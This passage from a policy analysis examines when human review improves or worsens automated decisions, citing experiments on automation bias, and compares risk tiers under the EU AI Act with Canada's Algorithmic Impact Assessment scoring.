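Review improves the program that errs 10% of the time but worsens the one that errs 4% of the time, because it has few errors to catch and many correct decisions to spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if the officer corrects more than they add:

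e × d > (1 − e) × w

which gives

e > w / (w + d)

For this officer, the break-even point is 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong, raises that point by reducing d. If the officer catches only a fifth of the errors, review helps only when the program errs more than 13% of the time. An update that makes the program more accurate can therefore make a useful review harmful, especially if officers pay less attention once they rarely see a mistake.

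The formula counts all errors equally, so an office still has to consider what each kind costs. Suppose the program refuses 1,000 claims, 40 of them wrongly, and the same officer reviews them all. The officer corrects 20 of the wrongful refusals but approves about 29 claimants who don't qualify. The number of errors rises from 40 to 49, but if a wrongful refusal costs €2,000 and a wrong approval costs €500, the loss falls from €80,000 to about €54,400.

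That saving is less than the €50,000 the reviews cost. If each wrongful refusal led to an eviction and cost €10,000, the reviews would save about €186,000 and be worth the money. An office can therefore have good reason to review every refusal even when the officer raises the overall error rate.

A second officer doesn't necessarily help. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions, with a formal way to settle disagreements. The way of settling them matters a lot. With a program that errs 10% of the time and officers who make their mistakes independently, the results would be:

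| Who can overturn the program | Combined error rate |
|---|---|
| One officer | 7.7% |
| Either of two officers | 7.8% |
| Two officers, with a third deciding if they disagree | 5.2% |

If either officer can overturn the program, they catch more errors but also reverse more correct decisions. Adding a third officer prevents most of these mistaken reversals, and that officer would have to review only about one case in ten. Real officers would gain less, because the same output is likely to mislead several of them.

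### What reviewers do in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of the early evidence. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary.

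People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on which was better at the task. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they must have overturned at least 5.5% of the AI's correct answers, even if they corrected none of its mistakes. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also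 better at knowing when to trust themselves.

AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so these experiments are dated. The loss from adding people to a stronger AI is more relevant now, because AI outperforms people at more tasks than before. But the results don't show that every way of combining people and AI causes this loss. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, and only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

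The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose had done well at adding up numbers or had paid back more of a loan.

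One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The discriminatory AI still changed whom they chose. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

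Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, rather than automation bias. The reviewers absorbed some of the AI's discrimination and also overrode good advice that conflicted with their own preferences. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, the EU Policy Lab's January 2025 summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The participants had only a few euros at stake and little guidance on when to override the AI, so trained staff might do better. But in later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which training alone may not change.

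Doctors show more of the classic automation bias. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and wrong recommendations made their choices worse when they came with easily understood explanations. Explaining a decision may therefore make a reviewer more confident without making them more accurate.

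More recent work is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. The review also cites a 2025 study in which some judges did better than the algorithm, so a court that looked only at the average judge would miss the people best able to oversee the algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first and then drifted back to their old habits. Testing reviewers in their first month may therefore be a poor way to predict how they will perform in their second year.

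Such comparisons are difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) offers a method that requires few assumptions for comparing a person, an algorithm and the two together.

In MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Alex Moehring reported disappointing results from giving AI tools to fact-checkers and radiologists. But NERDS, a research group in Denmark, found a clear benefit on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters working by hand produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and recruiters working with the AI produced the fairest lists. The lists were also fairer when recruiters deliberated more, which fits the argument for giving reviewers enough time.

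### Green's case against oversight mandates

A law that relies on human reviewers could do harm if they often fail, because it could make a bad system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies and argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency that might have rejected a program as too unreliable can buy it and promise that staff will catch the mistakes. If staff miss them, the agency and the vendor can blame the staff.

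According to EDPS, IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors. Many of the oncologists lacked the time, the tools or a good enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

Green also objects to laws that apply only to "solely automated" decisions, because an agency can escape them by adding a person who does almost nothing. An officer in the benefits office who spent ten seconds clicking "approve" on each of 1,000 refusals would finish in less than three hours.

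Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan. The benefits office would have to test its officers on claims with known errors before buying the program.

European regulators have since accepted much of this criticism but kept human oversight. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch data protection authority, treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human intervention. On that reading, a refusal would still fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions despite the officer's ten-second click. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025)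 reports that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use.

EDPS goes further with a "presumption of automation by default", under which an organisation should treat a system as making the decisions itself if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. EDPS also adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The last condition would rule out paying reviewers a bonus for clearing the most files.

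The 2026 checklist turns these conditions into working practices, such as a maximum workload per shift and the right to halt the system without reprisal. Like Green, the EDPS holds that review can't make up for a bad system. It says that if a system needs frequent intervention to avoid harm, the organisation shouldn't put it into use before dealing with the risks.

Gaube and colleagues assign some of the work of oversight to people other than the one reading each case. In their framework, frontline staff correct single outputs, others watch for patterns and can have the system retrained or redesigned, and compliance officers enforce the rules. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an office could not count its officers as a safeguard merely because their job description mentions the program.

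These replies deal with the officer who only clicks "approve", but they don't show that better conditions are enough. The checklist doesn't estimate how many more errors a reviewer would catch with a lower workload or better training. Until an office measures this for its own staff, it hasn't met Green's demand for evidence.

Some reasons to involve people don't depend on error rates. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, lists accountability and attention to individual circumstances alongside the correction of errors. A family may reasonably want a person to answer for an eviction. That is a good reason to require a human decision, but it doesn't justify accepting a less accurate program.

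### Whether a human in the loop should lower the tier

Some schemes put a system in a lower tier if a person makes the final decision. In the IMDRF matrix, a program that diagnoses a skin lesion ranks above one that helps a clinician diagnose it. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, and classification under US federal rules depends partly on whether a system's output is a "principal basis" for one.

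This approach makes some sense, because bad advice does no harm if the person who receives it ignores it, and the bird experiment shows that competent people can correct most of an AI's mistakes. A lower tier also gives an office more reason to keep experienced officers, since it would face stricter requirements without them.

But a lower tier depends on the reviewer catching errors, and the experiments show that how well reviewers do so varies greatly with the task, the person and the quality of the AI. It also rewards offices for appearing to review decisions, which takes much less effort than reviewing them. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US government AI policy on the untested assumption that it preserves accountability.

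Counting human oversight when assigning a tier can also be circular, because many schemes use the tier to decide how much oversight a system needs, as Kandikatla and Radeljić propose. If having an officer moves the benefits program into a lower tier, and that tier doesn't require an officer, the office could then remove the officer whose presence justified the lower tier.

By the same formula, a reviewer can make up for only so much unreliability. Suppose the office may make mistakes in at most 5% of cases. If its officer catches half the errors and spoils 3% of correct decisions, the program can err no more than 4.3% of the time, and such a program would meet the limit without review. If the limit were 8%, then with the officer's review the office could use a program that errs up to 10.6% of the time. Review is therefore least able to compensate for a weak program where the limit on errors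 is strictest.

It makes more sense to assign the tier as if the program acted alone, and then count the reviewer when deciding whether the office meets the threshold. IMDRF likewise advises categorising software before counting any safeguards. The office would still benefit from good officers, but it would have to show how good they are.

An agency can't show that human oversight works by reporting how often officers agree with the program. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate alone doesn't establish rubber-stamping, because a perfect reviewer would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was right 95% of the time. If a system errs in 10% of cases and reviewers overturn 5% of its outputs, the combined error rate could be anywhere from 5%, if every output they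 overturn was wrong, to 15%, if every one was right.

A better test is to slip cases with known errors into the officers' normal work, without harming any real claimant. Airport security does this by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If officers caught 25 of 50 planted errors, d would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%. If w is 3%, the break-even error rate would then be between about 4.5% and 7.7%, and the office would need more planted cases if its program's error rate fell in that range. To measure w, the office would also have to include correct decisions and count how many the officers overturned.

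Some programs belong in a lower tier because they hardly affect the decision, such as one that puts a claimant's documents in date order. An office can test how much a program affects decisions by giving officers the same files with either a correct or an incorrect output. If officers wrongly refuse 5% of eligible claimants after a correct output and 30% after an incorrect one, the program strongly influences the decision, even though an officer signs every letter.

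## The risk categories of the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a program that decides housing claims is high-risk even if an officer signs every decision letter. Its risk tier depends on what the provider intends the program to do, and neither a low error rate nor a quick appeals process can lower it.

### Sorting a system step by step

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Before determining a system's level, the provider checks whether it is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Software that only applies fixed rules written by officials will usually fall outside the Act, regardless of how much harm it does.

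The provider then has to rule out nine prohibited practices. These include social scoring, predicting crimes from people's personality traits alone, and inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. The ninth ban, on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, took effect in December 2026.

A system that passes this check can still be high-risk in one of two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), covers AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of such products, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A program that diagnoses skin lesions and needs a notified body's approval as a medical device is therefore high-risk under the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows how lawmakers clarified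 "safety component" in July 2026. For example, a program that only shortens waiting times for a lift doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure could endanger passengers.

Under the same amendment, the Act no longer applies directly to most AI in machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery now belongs to a group of products that follow their own sector's law. The AI in an industrial robot can still be high-risk, but very few of the Act's articles apply to it.

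The other way a system can be classified as high-risk is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces in its current form. The areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses on the list count, so pricing life and health insurance is included but pricing car insurance is not.

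A provider can escape the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if its system has a listed use but is intended only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's finished assessment unless someone properly reviews it
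- prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant laws

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The provider decides whether a system qualifies, but must write down its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. Authorities can check the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements.

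A system can be subject to transparency duties as well as the high-risk requirements. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for instance, must also make clear that it isn't a person. Systems outside these categories, such as most spam filters, are subject only to the general duty to support AI literacy. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation (10^25 operations in the 2024 text).

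| Category | Main consequence | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | A ban | February 2025; December 2026 for the ninth |
| Listed use (Annex III) | Duties on testing, accuracy, human oversight and more | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated product | Similar duties, partly through product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or its output | 2 August 2026 |
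| Everything else | No specific duties | – |

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules but not the transparency duties. However, they gave some providers of content-generating systems already on the market until December to comply.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells a program that reads CVs, scores each applicant and shows recruiters a ranking. It learned to do this from past hiring data, so it is an AI system. It doesn't use a prohibited practice, though a version that inferred nervousness from applicants' faces probably would, and it isn't part of a regulated product. But it is high-risk because Annex III includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The exemption doesn't apply because estimating how well somebody would do a job is profiling.

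The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) reach the same result for a nearly identical tool, even though recruiters in the example can overrule its ranking. According to the draft, human involvement can't change a system's purpose and can only help to show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

To leave the high-risk tier, the tool has to do something else. The table applies the draft to some variations:

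| What the tool does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels applicants "high fit" or "low fit" instead of ranking them | High-risk | It still evaluates them |
| Checks in an official register whether applicants are qualified lawyers | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Puts facts from CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Limited task with no material effect on selection |
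| Looks for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt | It only examines finished decisions |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker and shows the result to nobody else | Not a listed use | The jobseeker controls it, outside the recruitment process |

The program that looks for bias would lose its exemption and become high-risk if it also evaluated individual recruiters, because it would then be profiling them. The company also cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting its ranking tool into harmless-looking modules, because the European Commission would treat modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

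A tool outside the high-risk tier can still do similar harm. If the CV database fails to record a required qualification for 20 of 1,000 applicants, recruiters who search for it won't find those 20. Those applicants lose their chance of the job, just as if the ranking tool had put them last. Yet the provider doesn't have to declare how accurate the database is or design it for human oversight.

The draft would also exempt some software that spots incomplete forms and starts returning them to the applicant. In the benefits office, returning a complete form by mistake could delay a family's claim by weeks, which may be long enough for them to lose their flat.

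### What the provider's description decides

Because the tier depends on the intended purpose, providers have a reason to understate what their products are for. The Act defines that purpose by what providers write in their instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that presents an assistant as suitable for all kinds of work, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is taken to intend those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising shows recruiters using the assistant to pick candidates.

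A deployer can also change an AI system's purpose. If the benefits office set up an ordinary writing assistant to decide housing claims, the office could become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to meet the provider's duties, including testing, even though it didn't build the model and may know little about how it works.

### Where stakes and reversibility matter

These steps don't require the provider of the ranking tool to work out how much an applicant could lose, how often the tool is wrong, or whether anyone could correct a wrongful rejection. A tool that ranks applicants for a two-week summer job is in the same tier as one that ranks them for permanent jobs.

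Stakes and reversibility matter when the Commission changes the list of high-risk uses. Under Article 7, it can add a use in one of the eight areas on the list if the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that from the uses already there. Article 7(2) sets out 11 criteria, including how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether those people can avoid the system and whether somebody can override it. The Commission must also consider the likely benefits and any effective redress under EU law. Claims for damages don't count as redress, which makes sense because money can't reverse some kinds of harm.

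Tenant-screening software that estimates whether applicants can pay the rent probably evaluates their creditworthiness, which is a listed use. No listed use clearly covers software that scores applicants on complaints from former neighbours. The Commission could consider adding it to the list, since a rejected applicant may have nowhere else to go.

The Commission also has to consider how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, but under the Act, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. An eviction therefore doesn't count as easily reversible just because the office later repaid the rent. But this rule also makes the criterion much less useful for comparing uses, because the Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If a wrong exam grade and a wrong deportation both harm fundamental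 rights, neither counts as easily reversible, even though a school might correct the grade in a day.

If a system has a listed use, the reversibility of its decisions doesn't affect its classification. The European Commission interprets the phrase "significant risk of harm" in Article 6(3) narrowly. A system that meets one of the four conditions may be exempt even if some risk remains, and nobody separately assesses how much harm it could do. By the same reasoning, the provider of the ranking tool can't remove it from the high-risk tier by proving that it rarely makes mistakes.

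The severity of harm matters more in other parts of the Act. A component of a product counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The ban on manipulative AI covers only systems that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The Act comes closest to calculating the harm from errors in its rules on live face recognition by police in public places. Police may use it only for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people. They must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if they didn't use it, and how using it would affect everyone's rights. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve the use first. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. These rules determine whether police may use a system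 on a particular occasion, but they don't change the system's risk tier.

### Accuracy without a number

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the risks their system poses, reduce them and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Before selling a system, they must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand to suit its purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions. Neither article sets a maximum error rate. For most listed uses, including hiring and benefits, the provider checks its own compliance, without a notified body.

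Article 14, on human oversight, is similarly open-ended and doesn't specify what share of errors overseers should catch. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

The Act's one numerical rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities.

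A single error limit for all high-risk systems would make little sense. If an office accepts an expected loss of €10 per case, it can tolerate one error in 1,000 cases when each error costs €10,000, but one in 20 when each costs €200. An EU-wide limit of 1% would be ten times too lax for the first system and five times too strict for the second.

Letting the provider choose the threshold weakens the test. If early tests suggest that a program wrongly refuses about 3% of eligible families, the provider can set the threshold at 4%, run the final test and pass. Setting the threshold beforehand only stops the provider from changing it after seeing the final result. An authority could object that 4% is too high for housing support, but it couldn't cite a figure in the Act.

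The declared accuracy is still useful to the deployer, because the office can compare the provider's 3% with its own limit of one in 1,000 and decline to buy. To make that comparison, it needs separate rates for wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, which the Act doesn't expressly require providers to declare.

### Missing standards and later deadlines

Technical standards are supposed to make these duties more precise. If a provider follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

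The first standard came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, such as who tests a system and who handles incident reports. It doesn't specify how accurate a claims program should be. Later standards may not either, since Article 15 provides for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy but doesn't mention limits.

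Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were delayed. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, six days before the original deadline for listed uses.

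Postponing the rules gives providers time to prepare, but their systems can be used in the meantime. Until December 2027, the company can sell its ranking tool without meeting the Act's accuracy or oversight requirements, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. According to the European Commission, the Act covers older systems only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

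The guidelines on classification are also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared on 19 May. On its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, the European Commission invited comments until 23 July, before formal adoption. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

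### A list of uses or a measure of risk

Sorting by field of use can classify low-stakes decisions as high-risk and leave out high-stakes ones. A phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. An AI system that made such an assessment would be high-risk because it evaluates a person's creditworthiness. A program that handles home insurance claims isn't on the high-risk list, though wrongly refusing a claim after a fire could cost a family €200,000. The draft guidelines also leave out systems that score small business owners using only business data, yet an owner who can't get a loan may lose their livelihood.

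Like the IMDRF matrix, the list does not account for how likely an error is, although the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The provider of a more accurate ranking tool should find it easier to meet the requirements, but still has to go through the same procedures.

The closed list makes a provider's duties predictable, as tiers based on purpose generally do. The European Commission argues that it spares most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary burdens, and that classification has the same effect in every member state. If the tier depended on an estimate of risk, authorities in different countries could easily disagree about the same tool.

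The estimate would also be hard to make. By the rule of three, the company would need 3,000 good applicants, with no wrongful rejections among them, to show an error rate of at most one in 1,000. It would have to know which applicants were good, and employers rarely find out how a person they rejected would have done the job. The company would also have an interest in a low estimate. If the estimate were too low, the tool would go without the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake.

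These are good reasons to use a list, but the list gives less certainty than they suggest. In 2023, appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under a draft of the Act. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Lawmakers have since changed the text, so these figures are a poor guide to how many systems are high-risk today.

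Borderline systems are still difficult to classify. The European Commission's draft explanation of Annex III runs to almost 150 pages. In one of its examples, a tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications, but high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself. Many writing assistants can do both, so an assistant's tier may depend on how its provider advertises it.

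The Act lets evidence change the categories. The Commission reviews the list every year. It may add exemptions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must remove an exemption if such evidence shows that removal is necessary to protect people. The Commission can therefore correct a badly drawn category without asking every provider to prove how risky its product is.

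However, that evidence will come mostly from high-risk systems, whose providers must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. Providers of exempt systems have no such duties under the Act. If the CV database kept hiding qualified applicants, the Commission would probably learn of it only if some of them worked out that the database was the reason employers hadn't contacted them.

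## Public-sector rules in Canada and the United States

Canadian federal departments must answer questions about how much harm an AI system could do and whether that harm could be reversed, and the total score of their answers determines the system's tier. Providers can classify a system under the EU's AI Act without estimating the severity or reversibility of harm. US federal agencies compare each system with a written definition instead of scoring it. In both Canada and the United States, the agency that wants to use a system classifies it.

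### Which systems the Canadian directive covers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It was issued by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive binds about 97 institutions. It applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes programs that only give an officer a score or a summary and leave the decision to the officer.

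A program that doesn't use AI also counts if it applies rules that staff wrote from their own experience and judgement. A program that only does calculations, or checks a clear legal requirement such as a minimum age of 18, does not count. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, leaves out most rule-based software.

The directive doesn't apply to systems from before April 2020 unless a department has changed them significantly. It also excludes national security systems and the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt because of the law that governs it. The directive does cover pilots once their output contributes to decisions about real clients.

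### What each level requires

The directive sorts systems into four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed these definitions and requirements:

| Level | Likely impact | Outside experts | Who may decide | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | None | The system alone | Assistant deputy minister |
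| II | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | At least one | The system alone | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | At least one | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head |
| IV | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | At least two | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department, and an assistant deputy minister is one rank below.

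Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments didn't have to notify clients at Level I or get approval at Levels I and II. The 2024 proposal requires a plain-language notice at every level. At Level II and above, departments must also give their reasons when they refuse a client a benefit. Every department must offer timely, effective and easily accessible recourse, and must record complaints and cases where staff overrode the system.

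The changes appear to be mostly in force. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page from May 2026, mentions duties that were missing from the 2023 text, such as approving each update of an assessment. Its section numbers differ from those in the proposal, so some of the wording may also have changed. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that Levels II, III and IV need a review by outside experts.

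No level has a maximum error rate. Departments must test their systems for accuracy and bias, but they decide for themselves what result is good enough.

Moving from Level II to Level III is probably the most expensive step between levels, because a person has to make every final decision at Level III and above. If a department decides 10,000 claims a year and each officer decision costs $50, a Level II rating could save it up to $500,000 a year.

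### How the points add up

A department finds its system's level by completing the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Section | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
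| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

A system that scores up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. The cut-offs are about 42, 84 and 127 points.

The impact section contains the questions about reversibility, duration, and harm to people's rights, health and finances. A system with the maximum score in that section and no points elsewhere would have 52 points, or 31%, placing it in Level II. To reach Level III, where a person must decide, it would need more than 30 points from other sections, for things such as where its data comes from or whether its algorithm is a trade secret. A system with the maximum score for data and none for impact would score slightly higher, at 33%.

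This happens because the questionnaire sums points, so low-risk answers in one section can offset high-risk ones in another. The IMDRF's matrix avoids this by placing software used for several conditions in the highest category that any of them requires.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consulting the people affected and keeping an audit trail. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, or 62, can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points (53%) is at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points (45%), which is Level II, and so removes the requirement that a person make the final decision. On the current form, the deduction has this effect for any score from 87 to 99.

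Public Services and Procurement Canada received the 15% deduction for one of its systems, which lowered the system's score from 54 to 46 but left it in Level II. As the secretariat states, putting the safeguards required for a level in place doesn't change a system's level, but the deduction, which is based on answers to the mitigation questions, can.

Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should select the lowest-scoring option. A team that has never looked into how long a wrongful refusal affects people would therefore answer that the effects are brief. Investigating could only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so the team has a reason not to do it. Assigning the highest score to unknown answers would encourage teams to investigate.

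The secretariat limits the damage by requiring the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The department should know more by then, and it has to publish the final results. A few questions also have an "unsure" option, including one about whether the data represents the clients. Still, the department plans its safeguards around the early result, and it is difficult to add human decision-makers late in a project.

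### Two published assessments

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that predicts whether recalculating an employment insurance claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department trained the model on past claims. Officers may have to recalculate payments when new information about a claim comes in. This happens about 300,000 times a year, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. For claims that have ended or gone dormant, the department can close the cases in which the model predicts no change, and officers can concentrate on the others.

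The other assessment, the immigration department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers two tools that sort work permit applications from people already in Canada, including recent graduates. The tools apply rules written by staff and use no machine learning. They can mark an applicant as eligible, but they can't mark anyone as ineligible or recommend a refusal. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision.

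Both departments used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire:

| Question | Employment insurance | Work permits |
|---|---|---|
| Are the stakes very high? | No: 0 | Yes: 4 |
| Are the impacts reversible? | Reversible: 1 | Reversible: 1 |
| How long will they last? | Briefly: 1 | Months, some longer: 2 |
| How large is the economic impact? | Little or none: 1 | Little or none: 1 |
| Does the system exercise judgement? | No: 0 | Yes: 4 |
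| Does it use personal information? | Yes: 4 | Yes: 4 |
| Does it use several data sources? | Yes: 4 | Yes: 4 |
| Does it connect to other IT systems? | Yes: 4 | Yes: 4 |
| All other questions | 15 | 28 |
| **Total** | **30 (Level I)** | **52 (Level II)** |

### The claims that nobody recalculates

Questions about data account for 18 of the employment insurance model's 30 points. The seven questions about reversibility, duration and the kinds of harm add seven points in total, the minimum possible.

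Employment and Social Development Canada explained why the impacts are reversible by writing that the model would reduce the backlog and let officers focus on important cases. It used the same paragraph to explain its answers on duration, rights and equality. The paragraph may well be true, but it doesn't explain how a claimant who was owed money would get it.

The department reports that the model identifies claims with no change in benefits "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that 90% of the claims the model marks "no change" are marked correctly. In that case, if the department closed 100,000 claims marked this way, about 10,000 should have changed, some in the claimant's favour. It could also mean that the model identifies 90% of the claims that need no change. The other 10% would then go to an officer unnecessarily, which would waste time but cost claimants no money.

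The department describes the worst case as closing a claim that should have led to a higher benefit, but it doesn't report how often this happens. On the second reading, the 90% figure doesn't measure this error rate. Setting a deployment threshold would require knowing that rate separately, because a missed increase costs claimants money, while a missed decrease costs the insurance programme.

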